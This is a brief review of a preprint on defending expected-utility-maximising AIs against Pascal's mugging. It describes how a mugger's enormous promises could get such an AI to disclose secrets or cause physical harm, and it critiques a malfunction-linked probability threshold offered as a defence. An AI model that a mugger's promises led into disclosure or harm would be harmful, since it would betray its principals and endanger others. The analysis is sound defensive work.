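In the single-author preprint *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan points out that a mugger needn't ask for money. With a large enough promise, he can get an expected utility maximiser to disclose secrets or cause physical harm, and so replace its goals with his own. As a defence, Razdan proposes a form of probability discounting whose threshold depends on the AI's reliability. If the AI has one chance in 10^10 of being badly wrong about its whole situation, for example because of faulty hardware or corrupted software, it should ignore any hypothesis less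 likely than that. It would then ignore both the mugger's one chance in 10^20 and its own passcode idea.

Linking the threshold to the risk of malfunction makes it less arbitrary than most thresholds. But Razdan's main argument for it rests on the false claim that no evidence could ever make such a hypothesis more credible than a malfunction. An AI that watches 40 coin tosses should end up nearly certain of the sequence it saw, even though any particular sequence has a probability of about 10^-12. A malfunction could have produced the same record, but it could as easily have produced any of a trillion others, so the record is very little evidence of a malfunction.

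The preprint reports no experiments and doesn't discuss Kosonen's money pumps or the problem of repeated risks. If an AI with this threshold approved a billion transactions, each with a separate 5 in 10^11 chance of causing a disaster, it would ignore each chance and run a 5% risk of at least one disaster. Razdan also suggests that a committee of AIs could use a lower threshold, because a majority of its members are much less likely to malfunction at once than a single AI is to malfunction. For five independent AIs, the chance is about 10^-29. But the committee would then have to consider threats from a mugger whom each member alone would ignore, and it would pay him if 10^50 lives were at stake.
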